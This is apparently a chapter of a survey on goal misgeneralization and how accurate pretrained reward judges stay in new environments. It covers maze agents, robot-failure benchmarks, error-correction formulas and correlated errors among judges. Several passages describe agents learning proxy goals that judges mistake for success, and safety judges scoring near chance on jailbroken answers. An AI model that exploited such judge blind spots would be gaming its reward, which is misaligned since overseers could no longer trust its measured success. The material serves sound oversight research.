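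### Can a language model's preferences correct a wrong goal?

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) began with a correct reward, unlike the faulty ones in those studies, and used a language model to repair the goal the agent had learned from it. They used the maze in which Langosco and colleagues had found that the mouse runs to the corner. They placed the cheese at random within a region of the upper-right corner and tried region sizes from 1 to 10.

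For each size, the comparison was between two agents trained for 75 million steps each. One trained on the true reward throughout, and the other switched after 50 million steps to a reward based on GPT-4's preferences.

1. They described the maze and some of the agent's routes to GPT-4 and asked how training might fail to generalize. In 80% of the queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its location were confounded.
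2. They ran the half-trained agent in new mazes with the cheese placed anywhere and recorded 158 episodes.
3. They gave GPT-4 1,800 pairs of these episodes, written out as text, and asked which it preferred. They asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers, because GPT-4 tended to favour whichever episode came second.
4. They trained a small reward model on these preferences, then used it to continue training the agent in the original mazes.

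The agent itself therefore never trained in the wider mazes. They influenced it only through the reward.

| | Agent with the true reward | Agent with GPT-4's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the first 50 million steps | True reward | True reward |
| Reward for the last 25 million steps | True reward | Reward model |
| Mazes in which the agent trained | Cheese in the corner region | The same |
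| Mazes behind the preferences | None | Cheese anywhere |

In test mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, the second agent did better for region sizes 2 to 7 and 9, with the largest gain at size 4. The two agents did about equally well for sizes 1, 8 and 10. Both always earned the maximum reward in their training mazes.

The result at size 1 is expected. The cheese is then in the corner in every training maze, so no reward can favour one goal over the other, even if GPT-4 preferred the right behaviour in wider mazes. With a larger region, the cheese is sometimes a few squares from the corner. The true reward hardly penalises a mouse for passing through the corner first, as long as it reaches the cheese. Nait El Barj and Sautory think the new reward did penalise heading for the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, which would explain the gains.

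The study doesn't establish this, because the new reward differed from the true one in several ways. It was based on GPT-4's judgement and on episodes in wider mazes. It could also vary from step to step, whereas the true reward comes only when the mouse reaches the cheese. Any of these differences could have changed what the mouse learned.

One could separate them by training a reward model of the same design on correct preferences for the same 1,800 pairs, since the simulator records which episodes reached the cheese. If an agent trained with that reward model did equally well, the gain would not depend on anything special in GPT-4's judgement. A reward model based on GPT-4's preferences among episodes from the original mazes would show whether the wider mazes mattered. A third agent could train on the true reward in the wider mazes for its last 25 million steps, which would show how much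 improvement was possible. Nait El Barj and Sautory left out this last comparison because they wanted a method for cases where designers cannot change the training environment or have no reward for the wider one.

There is also little information on how accurate the reward was. In a separate test on 100 routes, half of which reached the cheese, GPT-4 was right 77% of the time about whether the mouse had got there, though it could solve only 10% of the mazes itself. The researchers checked the reward model against GPT-4's preferences rather than against true outcomes, so any mistakes the reward model had copied from GPT-4 would have counted as correct.

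The paper also doesn't report how often each mouse went to the corner, to the cheese or to neither, so a higher test reward could partly reflect better navigation rather than a better goal. The pattern of a gain at size 9 but none at 8 or 10 may also be chance variation between training runs, since there was only one agent for each reward at each size.

The agents trained on the true reward give clearer evidence than those trained on GPT-4's preferences. Their results replicate Langosco and colleagues' finding of goal misgeneralization from a correct reward. The results for the agents trained on GPT-4's preferences suggest that a different reward can reduce the problem when the training mazes separate the two goals at least a little, but they don't show whether the judge's accuracy was responsible.

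## How much do pretrained judges degrade when the environment changes?

The robot judges in the previous section made their mistakes in the training environments. Broad training and held-out tests also depend on a judge's accuracy in environments where nobody has checked it. How much accuracy a judge loses there varies widely with what has changed.

### The early case for pretrained judges

Before pretrained judges, a typical learned reward model covered a fixed set of tasks under fixed conditions, and a new camera angle could require new labels. Du and colleagues tested whether their fine-tuned Flamingo would be more robust to such changes than "bespoke" detectors that other researchers had designed for the same tasks. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and equals 0.5 for a judge that guesses.

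In the simulated household, both detectors learned from about 547,000 labelled episodes. On new episodes of the same kind, Flamingo scored 0.83 and the bespoke detector 0.81. The researchers then tested both on tasks missing from the training data, such as arranging objects in a square when training had included only arcs and triangles. The bespoke detector fell to 0.50, which is chance, and Flamingo to 0.59. Human raters score about 0.88, because they sometimes disagree with one another. Flamingo transferred better than the bespoke detector, but its margin over chance fell from 0.33 to 0.09.

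The stronger evidence came from a real robot arm that inserted gears into a basket and removed them. Both kinds of detector learned from images taken by a camera at the front. When the researchers switched to a camera at the back, balanced accuracy fell by 0.11 to 0.48 for the bespoke detectors, depending on the task, and by at most 0.08 for Flamingo. Extra objects in the basket reduced it by up to 0.27 for the bespoke detectors and by at most 0.05 for Flamingo. Flamingo was worse than the bespoke detectors on all six tasks with the front camera but better on five of them with the back camera.

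These results required a lot of labelled data from the same household or robot. Without fine-tuning, Flamingo performed close to chance in the household. After training on videos of everyday activities filmed with head-mounted cameras, it scored 0.99 on those videos but only 0.62 on new ones.

Baumli and colleagues compared CLIP models with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them. Larger models gave more accurate rewards on a fixed set of household episodes, and agents trained on those rewards earned higher true rewards on held-out goals. They concluded that better vision-language models might eventually train general agents without fine-tuning for the task. Today's models are far larger, so we can now see how much of this has come true.

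### Thirteen judges on fourteen collections of robot video

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 recorded attempts by robot arms. The recordings come from 14 public collections, 12 of real robots and two of simulated ones, and keep the labels the original researchers assigned. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally, whereas earlier benchmarks often created failures by editing a successful recording or pairing it with a different instruction. A judge may learn to recognise the editing.

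The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77, so it misjudged about one in four attempts. Its scores on individual collections ranged from 0.60 to 0.90. It did best on tasks where success can be judged by which object moved and where it went. On a collection of assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully seated, none of the 13 judges scored above about 0.60, and their average was 0.52.

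Five of the judges were general models fine-tuned to detect robot failures. All five scored below their base models, although two of the differences were smaller than 0.01. Guardian, one of those two, nearly matched its base model only because of two collections released by its own developers. Without those collections, it scored 0.60 and its base model scored 0.64.

Another specialist, RoboFAC-7B, shows how a good published score can hide a useless judge. Its developers reported an accuracy of 80.6% on a test with 960 failures and 244 successes. On a balanced sample from the same collection, it called all 30 failures failures, but it also called 28 of the 30 successes failures. Its sensitivity is therefore 2/30, and its specificity is 1. On the developers' own test these rates would give

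$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{960\times 1+244\times\frac{2}{30}}{1204}\approx 0.81$$

which is close to the published figure. Its balanced accuracy is 0.53.

Navasardyan and colleagues also read some of the reasoning that one general model, Gemma-4-31B, produced before its wrong answers. The reasoning often described the evidence as unclear, but the model still answered "success". In one recording, a robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl and the apple doesn't appear in any later frame, yet the model's reasoning describes it as visible in the bowl. In another, grapes look as if they are in the gripper from one camera, but two other cameras show them still on the table. This was an informal reading of a small share of one model's errors, so it doesn't establish a general bias toward "success". RoboFAC-7B and another specialist model are strongly biased toward answering "failure".

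Gemma's wrong answers already came with longer reasoning than its right ones, so more reasoning did not seem likely to help. Cropping the picture did help. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash pick out the region that would settle the outcome, without telling it what the outcome was, and then judge only that region. Mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797, with 223 wrong verdicts corrected and 160 right ones made wrong. On one simulated collection with small objects in a wide view, the score rose from 0.69 to 0.80, but on assembly only from 0.57 to 0.59.

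### A judge tuned for one robot

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) tests the same judge in familiar and unfamiliar conditions, whereas FailBench compares many sources without making that comparison. The judge is a 27-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 52,598 episode records, some of them from the SO-101, a low-cost robot arm. The first test used 268 new recordings of the same arm, and the second used 459 recordings from laboratories and robots that were absent from the fine-tuning data. The table also includes the base model, which received the same pictures as the fine-tuned model, and two general models, which received only four pictures.

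| Judge | AUROC, SO-101 | AUROC, unseen labs and robots | Balanced accuracy, SO-101 | Balanced accuracy, unseen labs and robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 0.993 | 0.890 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Its base model | 0.979 | 0.900 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.987 | 0.862 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.978 | 0.861 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

Specialisation does not explain most of RoboJev's fall from 0.993 to 0.890, because the base model and the two general models also fell, and none of them had been tuned for the SO-101. The second set may be harder to judge. Fine-tuning improved balanced accuracy by 0.07 on the familiar arm and brought no detectable benefit elsewhere. It could also have done harm without the penalty that Chen applied, on part of the data, for departing from the base model's predictions. A version trained without this penalty reached an AUROC of only 0.847 on the unseen robots,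 though the size of the difference is uncertain because each version was trained only once.

Performance dropped less on new tasks with the familiar arm than in new laboratories. RoboJev still scored 0.925 on the two SO-101 tasks that were missing from the fine-tuning data.

RoboJev also became less well calibrated: its stated probabilities matched how often robots succeeded less closely. The average gap between the two rose from 0.03 on the SO-101 to 0.15 on the unseen robots, where its probabilities were often too low. A change of environment can therefore make the usual cut-off between "success" and "failure" unsuitable, even when a judge still ranks episodes fairly well. Robometer, which the drawer experiments used as a reward, is an extreme case. On the unseen robots its AUROC was 0.818, but its balanced accuracy at the standard cut-off of 0.5 was only 0.60. A few labelled episodes from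 the new environment could help choose a better cut-off, but they would not help a judge that ranks failures above successes.

The two benchmarks share some sources, which allows a rough check on whether newer models have solved the problem. On recordings from ArmnetBench, the collection of SO-101 episodes, the best score in FailBench was 0.78, while GPT-6 Astra scored 0.93 in Chen's test. On recordings from Robometer's collection of unfamiliar robots, the best score in FailBench was 0.83, while GPT-6 Astra scored 0.78. The two studies selected different episodes and showed the models different numbers of frames. The choice of episodes evidently affects the score about as much as the choice of model, so a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to how reliable a judge will be in the next environment.

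Chen's third test used 200 videos uploaded by hobbyists and researchers, and the annotator couldn't tell what happened in 65 of them. RoboJev judged 93% of the other 135 correctly, but an agent's designers would need a verdict on all 200.

### Why RoboReward's own benchmark looks better

*RoboReward* tested 22 models as judges on 2,831 episodes, measuring how far their 1-to-5 scores were from the correct ones. Its own 8-billion-parameter judge had the lowest average error, 0.67, compared with 0.89 for the model it was built from. But that judge's average error ranged from 0.10 on one collection of episodes to 1.39 on another, in which two arms handle a towel. GPT-5's ranged from 0.21 to 1.37 across collections.

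In FailBench, the same RoboReward judge scored 0.62, below its base model's 0.68. One likely reason for the reversal is that *RoboReward* had mostly recordings of successful demonstrations, so it created failures by cutting them short or pairing them with instructions the robot had not carried out. It made the training data and most of the test data this way, though people checked the test labels. On the part of the test data with naturally occurring failures, fine-tuning reduced the error by only 0.08, compared with 0.23 on the rest.

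Another of their experiments supports this reading. When they trained a smaller judge without any of the constructed failures, its error on the naturally occurring ones stayed at about 0.80, but its error on the whole benchmark rose from 0.85 to 1.45. The researchers conclude that failures from one robot platform are too narrow to teach a general judge. That may be right, but we would also expect this result if judges do best on failures produced in the same way as those in their training data.

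The benchmark's error examples come from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model trained on robotics data. It gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that had left a drawer closed, and 2 out of 5 to one that had opened it. It also gave full marks when a robot held a toy monkey above a towel instead of putting it down. When asked to describe the closed-drawer video, it named the objects correctly but reported a grasp and a pull that had not happened.

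### Language-model judges and changing answers

A language-model judge has two inputs that can change independently, the prompt and the response. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of changing each in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They used a small reward model that picks the better of two summaries, and translated the text to be summarised (the prompt), the summaries (the responses), or both from English into French, Spanish or German. The model's accuracy was 72.3% with everything in English, 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated responses and 64.4% with both translated.

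The loss from translated prompts may be small because the judge hardly uses the prompt. When the researchers replaced words in the prompt at random, accuracy fell surprisingly little, even when they replaced every word. A judge that ignores most of the prompt will also fail to notice when a good answer responds to the wrong request, much as Robometer missed which drawer the instruction named.

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied a more natural change in answers, the arrival of better models. They fine-tuned three models as judges with three training methods each, using answers from older, weaker models. Each judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model to a competition-style maths problem with a known solution, and had to pick the correct one in both orders. All nine judges were less accurate on answers from newer, stronger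 models.

Much of the loss must come from the mismatch between the answers in training and in testing. Singh and colleagues also tested nine judges trained on the newer answers, and eight were more accurate on those answers than on the older ones. The questions were the same throughout, so a stronger model's mistakes being harder to spot cannot explain both this result and the loss. Retraining on newer answers improved accuracy on them by up to 7.6 percentage points. Nearly all the judges also did worse on new questions than on new answers to questions they had trained on.

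Judges of harmful content face larger changes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels on answers that four language models gave to harmful requests, often under deliberate attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and their accuracy depended on the attack, the model and the subject of the request. Changing the score threshold for calling an answer harmful would not have helped much, because the scores also ranked harmful answers against harmless ones poorly. For one judge and one of the models, AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks.

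These figures exaggerate how badly the judges do on ordinary cases. To save labelling effort, the researchers kept only answers that another automatic judge had already called harmful, which removed the easy refusals and left many answers that merely look harmful. But the sample is quite relevant to an agent trained on a judge's reward. Training makes behaviour the judge approves of more common, so the agent's failures are also more likely to look like successes.

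### New scenes, new behaviour and new instructions

Three things can change when an agent moves to a new environment, and a judge may remain accurate under one change but not another. The scene or task may be new, for example if the maze has dark walls. The trained policy may behave in ways absent from the recordings used to check the judge, such as circling the cheese without touching it. The instruction may also change, for example from "reach the cheese" to "fetch the food".

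The table compares how far judges' scores fell under different changes to the environment. A judge that guesses scores 0.5, so the last column gives the share of each judge's advantage over guessing that remained after the change. For RoboJev, it is (0.782 − 0.5)/(0.952 − 0.5), or 62%.

| Change | Judge | Before | After | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene: extra objects | Flamingo, six gear tasks (Du and colleagues) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 98% |
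| Scene: another camera | Flamingo, six gear tasks (Du and colleagues) | 0.90 | 0.84 | 85% |
| Scene: unseen labs and robots | RoboJev (Chen) | 0.95 | 0.78 | 62% |
| Behaviour: new agents, known tasks | Flamingo, household (Du and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.85 | All |
| Behaviour: translated responses | Reward model (LeVine and colleagues) | 0.72 | 0.66 | 70% |
| Instruction: translated prompts | Reward model (LeVine and colleagues) | 0.72 | 0.70 | 91% |
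| Task, instruction and agents all new | Flamingo, household (Du and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.59 | 28% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the tests differ in difficulty and translation only crudely approximates new behaviour. Flamingo performed well when the view changed but the task stayed the same. It lost most of its advantage when it had to identify what counted as success in an unfamiliar task. Moving the cheese in a maze is more like changing the view, because "reach the cheese" means the same thing wherever the cheese is.

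Flamingo judged the behaviour of new agents as accurately as familiar behaviour, but those agents had not been trained on Flamingo's verdicts, so they had no particular tendency to produce the failures that Flamingo mistakes for successes. An agent trained on the judge's own reward can acquire that tendency, as the drawer experiments showed, so its behaviour is a harder test of the judge than an unrelated agent's.

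There is less evidence about wording. In experiments with apps on an Android phone, Baumli and colleagues found that agents did worse when the prompt was "Open [app]" than when it described the result, as in "Screenshot of [app] on Android". They suggest this is because captions in CLIP's training data are more like descriptions than commands. Chen did not test rephrased instructions, but describes sensitivity to them as a known weakness of such judges.

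In practice these changes occur together. A mouse that has never met dark walls may start to wander, so the judge has to assess new behaviour in a new scene. In the translation study, performance fell by 7.9 points when the prompt and the response both changed, only slightly less than the 8.6-point sum of the separate losses. Testing a judge on old behaviour in the new scene, or on new behaviour in the old scene, could therefore overestimate its performance when both change.

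### Random errors and errors that favour a proxy

Balanced accuracy weights all missed successes equally and all false successes equally. But a test of which goal an agent has learned also depends on which failures the judge mistakes for successes.

Suppose a mouse reaches the cheese in a share *q* of the held-out mazes, goes to the corner in a share *c* and gets lost in a share *n*, with *q* + *c* + *n* = 1. Let *s* be the judge's sensitivity, and let *f*~c~ and *f*~n~ be the shares of corner trips and lost trips that it calls successes. The mouse's expected score is

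$$\text{judged success}=s\,q+f_c\,c+f_n\,n$$

If the judge makes the same share of mistakes on both kinds of failure, so that *f*~c~ = *f*~n~ = *f*, this becomes *f* + (*s* − *f*)*q*. As long as *s* is greater than *f*, these random errors shrink the differences between the mice's scores, but a mouse that reaches the cheese more often still gets a higher score.

If *f*~c~ is much larger than *f*~n~, the order can reverse. The table compares two invented judges on a check set in which a fifth of the failures are corner trips.

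| | Judge with random errors | Judge that favours the corner |
|---|---|---|
| True successes called successes | 80% | 80% |
| Corner trips called successes | 20% | 80% |
| Lost trips called successes | 20% | 5% |
| Balanced accuracy on the check set | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Score of a mouse that reaches the cheese 60% of the time and otherwise gets lost | 56% | 50% |
| Score of a mouse that goes to the corner 90% of the time and otherwise gets lost | 20% | 72.5% |

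Both judges have the same balanced accuracy, but the second gives the higher score to the mouse with the wrong goal. Testing in more mazes with the second judge would only make the experimenter more confident in the wrong conclusion.

A general bias towards one answer is a milder problem. RoboFAC-7B labels nearly everything a failure, so it would score every mouse close to zero, which would make the mice hard to tell apart but would not specifically favour the corner. The contradictory drawer scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 look more like noise, though two examples are too few to tell.

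The errors on physical contact are more worrying because several of them share the same bias. The toy held above the towel earned full marks, and in FailBench, Gemma accepted a bolt as inserted after a robot had carried it to the hole and given it half a turn. In both cases the judge gave credit for getting the object into position, although the task was unfinished. A robot that has learned to bring things to the right place, but not to finish the job, would score well with such a judge.

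Whether a judge notices that the agent acted on the wrong object seems to depend on the judge. In the recordings that Navasardyan and colleagues inspected, the judges mostly caught these failures, but Robometer and RoboReward could not reliably tell the right drawer from the wrong one. The researchers could not count errors by type across FailBench because its sources don't share a way of classifying failures, so its scores don't show how often a judge accepts a particular proxy. An experimenter has to measure that directly, using labelled examples of the intended outcome and the proxy outcome in the new environment.

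Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In FailBench, a majority vote of the best three judges scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone, even though the errors of any two judges overlapped by only 28% on average. On assembly, the vote scored only 0.55. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its safety judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. When the other three judges had all misjudged an answer, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time. If judges share a preference for the proxy, their agreement is not evidence that the agent has learned the intended goal.

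### Do judges generalize further than the policies they train?

If a judge stays accurate in environments where the policy fails, it can reveal the failure and help correct it. Du and colleagues expected judges to usually stay accurate in such environments. A judge needs to recognise what the robot should achieve, while a policy also needs to know how to achieve it. For example, a judge can give the same verdict on many ways of lifting a cup, but a policy has to find a grip that works. A pretrained judge also has an advantage over a policy trained from scratch because it has already encountered many kinds of objects, such as cheese and walls.

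The argument is weaker where success depends on fine detail, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. A policy can succeed by pushing a peg until it stops moving, without having to tell from a picture whether the peg is seated. The assembly scores suggest that a judge often can't tell. Many robot policies now also start from pretrained models, so broad training is no longer an advantage unique to the judge.

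None of the studies in this section measured a judge and the policy it trained under the same shift. Du and colleagues changed the camera for the judge but did not test a policy under that change. Baumli and colleagues tested their agents on held-out goals but measured CLIP's accuracy separately, on a fixed set of recordings. *RoboJev* and FailBench contain no policies trained on the judges' verdicts. The earlier block-arranging experiment by Bahdanau and colleagues comes closer. Their policy did badly after the blocks changed, and the frozen reward model could still help to retrain it. However, the change hardly altered what the reward model had to recognise.

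A direct comparison would measure the policy and the judge in the same training and held-out environments. It would report how often the policy actually reached the intended goal, the proxy goal or neither, and how often the judge called each of those outcomes a success. The two results need different scales because guessing gives a judge a balanced accuracy of 0.5, while a random policy may almost never succeed.

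The judge's average accuracy could still be misleading. Suppose a mouse reaches the cheese in every light maze but runs to the corner in every dark one, and a tenth of the mazes are dark. A judge that is right about all the light mazes and wrong about all the dark ones would be 90% accurate, but would miss every one of the mouse's failures. A judge that was right only 80% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over light and dark mazes, would be much more useful because it would catch most of the failures.

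## How can the learned goal be measured when the judge may be wrong in the new environment?

Suppose two mice each reach the cheese in 90% of their training mazes, and a frozen judge gives both a score of 86%. They then move to two different sets of new mazes, where the first mouse's score drops to 65% and the second's stays at almost 85%. With the invented numbers below, the first mouse learned the right goal and the second learned a wrong one, although their scores make it look the other way round.

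### Two scores that mislead in opposite directions

Write θ for the share of episodes in which the agent truly succeeds (in the earlier theorems the letter stood for a maze layout). Let *q*~1~ be the judge's sensitivity and *q*~0~ its specificity. The judge reports success in a share *q*~1~ of the true successes and, by mistake, in a share 1 − *q*~0~ of the failures. Its expected score is therefore

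$$p = q_1\,\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

| | True success θ | Sensitivity *q*~1~ | Specificity *q*~0~ | Judge's score *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both mice, training mazes | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| First mouse, new mazes | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Second mouse, new mazes | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.845 |

The first mouse's new mazes have dark walls. The mouse still reaches the cheese 90% of the time, but the judge misses 30% of those successes, so the mouse's score looks like a goal failure.

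The second mouse learned to go to yellow things. Its new mazes contain a yellow block as well as the cheese, and it goes to the block 70% of the time. The judge accepts 80% of those trips as successes. Real successes contribute 28.5 percentage points to the mouse's score and trips to the block contribute 56, so two thirds of its apparent successes are failures. A mouse that always went to the block in these mazes would score 80%.

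### Correcting the score

If the error rates are known, the equation can be solved for the true success rate. Collecting the terms in θ gives *p* = (*q*~0~ + *q*~1~ − 1)θ + (1 − *q*~0~), and so

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges. The formula requires *q*~0~ + *q*~1~ to be greater than 1. If the sum is exactly 1, the judge gives the same score whatever the agent does, and no correction can recover the truth.

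With the error rates from the new mazes, the correction works for both mice:

$$\frac{0.65+0.80-1}{0.70+0.80-1}=0.90,\qquad \frac{0.845+0.20-1}{0.95+0.20-1}=0.30$$

An experimenter who had checked the judge only in the training mazes would use 0.95 for both rates instead:

$$\frac{0.65+0.95-1}{0.95+0.95-1}\approx 0.67,\qquad \frac{0.845+0.95-1}{0.95+0.95-1}\approx 0.88$$

After the correction, the first mouse still appears to have a goal failure, and the second looks even better than it did on its raw score. The correction needs labelled episodes from the held-out environment.

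### Why the error rates can change when the judge does not

Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's error rates on true successes and on true failures are the same in the labelled episodes as in the test. The success rate itself may differ between the two. In a simulation, they kept the true success rate at 50% in the test and varied it from 25% to 75% in the labelled data. Their estimate stayed unbiased, but three other ways of using the labels gave biased estimates.

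Dark walls break the assumption by making the judge worse at its task. The yellow block breaks it in a less obvious way. Specificity is an average over all kinds of failure, so it depends on how common each kind is. Suppose the judge always accepts 80% of trips to a yellow block and 2% of trips on which the mouse gets lost. If blocks account for about 4% of the failures in training, the judge accepts

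$$0.04\times 0.80+0.96\times 0.02\approx 0.05$$

of all failures there, which gives the specificity of 0.95 in the table. In the new mazes every failure is a trip to the block, so the specificity is 0.20. The judge treats each kind of failure exactly as it did before.

This is a serious problem for experiments on goal misgeneralization, because they are designed to change the mix of failures. A narrowly trained mouse fails by pursuing the proxy, while a broadly trained one may fail mostly by getting lost. The judge's specificity can therefore differ between the two mice, even in the same held-out mazes.

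The mix can also shift for reasons unrelated to goals. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of agents that operate a computer. When runs went past 16 steps, the share of failures that the judge accepted rose from 20% to 37%, because the last five screenshots are not enough to confirm that a long task was completed. The same judge could therefore accept more of an agent's failures if the agent takes more steps in an unfamiliar environment.

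Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses, correcting within each group and then combining the results. For goals, the natural groups are the outcomes, but a yes-or-no judge doesn't identify which outcome occurred. Its score combines all the trips it accepts, whether they are successes, proxy trips or lost trips. Even if the judge's acceptance rate for each outcome is known, different mixtures of outcomes can give the same score. With the rates above, the second mouse's score of 84.5% could come from a mouse that goes to the cheese 30% of the time and to the block otherwise, or from one that reaches the cheese 89% of the time and otherwise gets lost.

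The experimenter can instead ask the judge which of the three things happened. Lee and colleagues extend the correction to this case. They put the judge's error rates in a matrix *C*, where the entry in row *a* and column *b* is the probability that the judge reports outcome *a* when *b* happened. If **p** lists the shares the judge reports and **θ** the true shares, then

$$\mathbf{p}=C\,\boldsymbol{\theta},\qquad \boldsymbol{\theta}=C^{-1}\mathbf{p}$$

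provided that the matrix has an inverse. A judge that cannot tell the block from the cheese will have two nearly identical columns, and the estimate will be wildly unstable. The method also needs enough labels for every outcome. Lee and colleagues simulated six categories with 200 labelled items. The correction usually helped, but for one category with a true count of 300, the raw estimate averaged 322 and the corrected one 280, hardly an improvement.

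### Is it better to correct the judge or ignore it?

Estimating the judge's error rates takes human labels, and people could spend the same effort labelling the agent's own episodes. To compare the two, let *n* now be the number of judged episodes, *m*~1~ the number of labelled successes and *m*~0~ the number of labelled failures. The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

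The corrected estimate is imprecise mainly because the denominator is small. For the second mouse, *q*~0~ + *q*~1~ − 1 is 0.15, so the correction magnifies an error in the judge's score nearly seven times. The table gives approximate 95% margins for 1,000 judged episodes and 200 human labels.

| Use of the 200 labels | First mouse (true success 90%) | Second mouse (true success 30%) |
|---|---|---|
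| Estimate the judge's error rates from 100 successes and 100 failures, then correct its score | ±17 points | ±40 points |
| Label 200 of the mouse's episodes at random and ignore the judge | ±4 points | ±6 points |
| Label 100 episodes the judge accepted and 100 it rejected | ±4 points | ±8 points |

For both mice, ignoring the judge is far better than correcting it. Lee and colleagues derive that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% for the correction to beat ignoring the judge, even with unlimited judged episodes. At 95%, the correction has the lower variance whenever the true success rate is between about 6% and 94%. The same paper tested seven language models as judges of chatbot answers on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat using human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini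 was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. The best robot-video judge in FailBench had a balanced accuracy of only 0.77. That isn't promising, but it doesn't rule the correction out, since a judge with very unequal error rates can still help at some success rates.

The correction has one advantage in that its labels can be reused. If ten agents fail in similar ways, one set of 200 labels can serve all of them, whereas labelling episodes at random requires 200 labels for each agent. Reusing labels is riskiest when the agents have learned different goals.

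The last row of the table is often the most informative use of a small budget. Let *a* be the share of accepted episodes that are true successes and *b* the share of rejected episodes that are. Then

$$\theta = p\,a+(1-p)\,b$$

This holds whatever the judge's error rates are, as long as the labelled episodes are random samples from the agent's own accepted and rejected episodes in that environment. The labelled episodes also show which mistake the judge is making. About 77% of the first mouse's rejected episodes are real successes, so a person who watched 30 of them would find about 23 trips to the cheese. Only about 34% of the second mouse's accepted episodes are real successes, so a person who watched 30 accepted episodes would find about 20 trips to the block. Watching videos for an hour would have been enough to reverse both conclusions at the start of this section.

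### Measuring outcomes without the judge

In a simulator, the easiest independent measure is still a program that reads the simulator's state, but these programs can also be wrong. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers check programs that act in the physical world. It cites an analysis of failed robot episodes, about a quarter of which involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it. An agent that followed the instruction exactly could fail such a check.

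Mistakes of this kind are easier to fix than a judge's, since someone can correct the condition and rescore the stored episodes. A harder problem is that nobody can write such a program for many tasks, which is why researchers turned to pretrained judges. Results from a simulator may also fail to carry over to the physical robot.

People can judge almost anything they can watch, but they are slow and they disagree. Navasardyan and colleagues note that researchers typically compare robot policies on 20 to 30 physical trials. With 25 trials and a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±20 points, too wide to detect most differences between agents. RoboArena used a larger sample, comparing seven policies over 600 episodes at seven institutions, and its evaluators did not know which policy they were watching. Blinding matters here too, because a person who knows that a mouse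 had narrow training, or who has already seen the judge's verdict, may let that influence how they judge doubtful cases.

Raters also need a written definition of success. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts a robot's attempt to open a book as a success only if the cover passes a set angle and is still open at the end. A test of goals needs equally specific definitions of the proxy outcome and of "neither". For example, the experimenter should decide before watching any videos how to classify a mouse that touches the block on its way to the cheese.

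### Trying the judge on known behaviour first

Before testing a trained agent, the experimenter can produce episodes whose outcomes are known in advance. In a maze, a simple path-finding program can steer one mouse to the cheese and another to the yellow block, while a third wanders. On a physical robot, a person can steer the arm to the right object and then to the wrong one. The judge then scores these episodes in the held-out environment.

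This is similar to the check before training in *CriticHack*, except that the episodes come from the new environment and don't depend on any policy's behaviour. It can therefore cover a proxy outcome that the initial policy hardly ever produced. It takes little effort and needs no labels, because the script determines the outcome. If the judge accepts none of 50 scripted trips to the block, the true acceptance rate is probably below 6%. If it accepts 40 of them, its score can't be used to tell whether a mouse prefers cheese.

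This test is good for rejecting a judge, but a judge that passes still needs checking on the trained agent's own episodes. A scripted mouse takes a clean route and stops at its target, while a trained mouse may circle the block, brush against the cheese or stop just short of it. Judges can also do better on staged failures than on natural ones, as the results with RoboReward suggested. Like the *CriticHack* check, the scripts cover only the proxies that someone has thought of.

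### Does a second judge help?

A second judge is cheap to add, but it helps only as far as its mistakes differ from the first one's. If *k* judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, a standard approximation treats them as

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured these correlations on pairs of text answers where the better one was known. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, all from different companies, each picked the better answer 91–93% of the time. Their errors still had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At these rates, when one is wrong, each of the others is also wrong roughly 60% of the time. Ten judges built from five smaller open models were equivalent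 to about 3.5 independent judges.

How hard smaller models find an item does not explain why more accurate judges share more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for this difficulty, in case the strong judges shared errors because only the hard cases were left, and the correlation between their errors hardly changed. Strong and weak judges shared few errors with each other, but a panel that mixed them was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote among the three strong judges.

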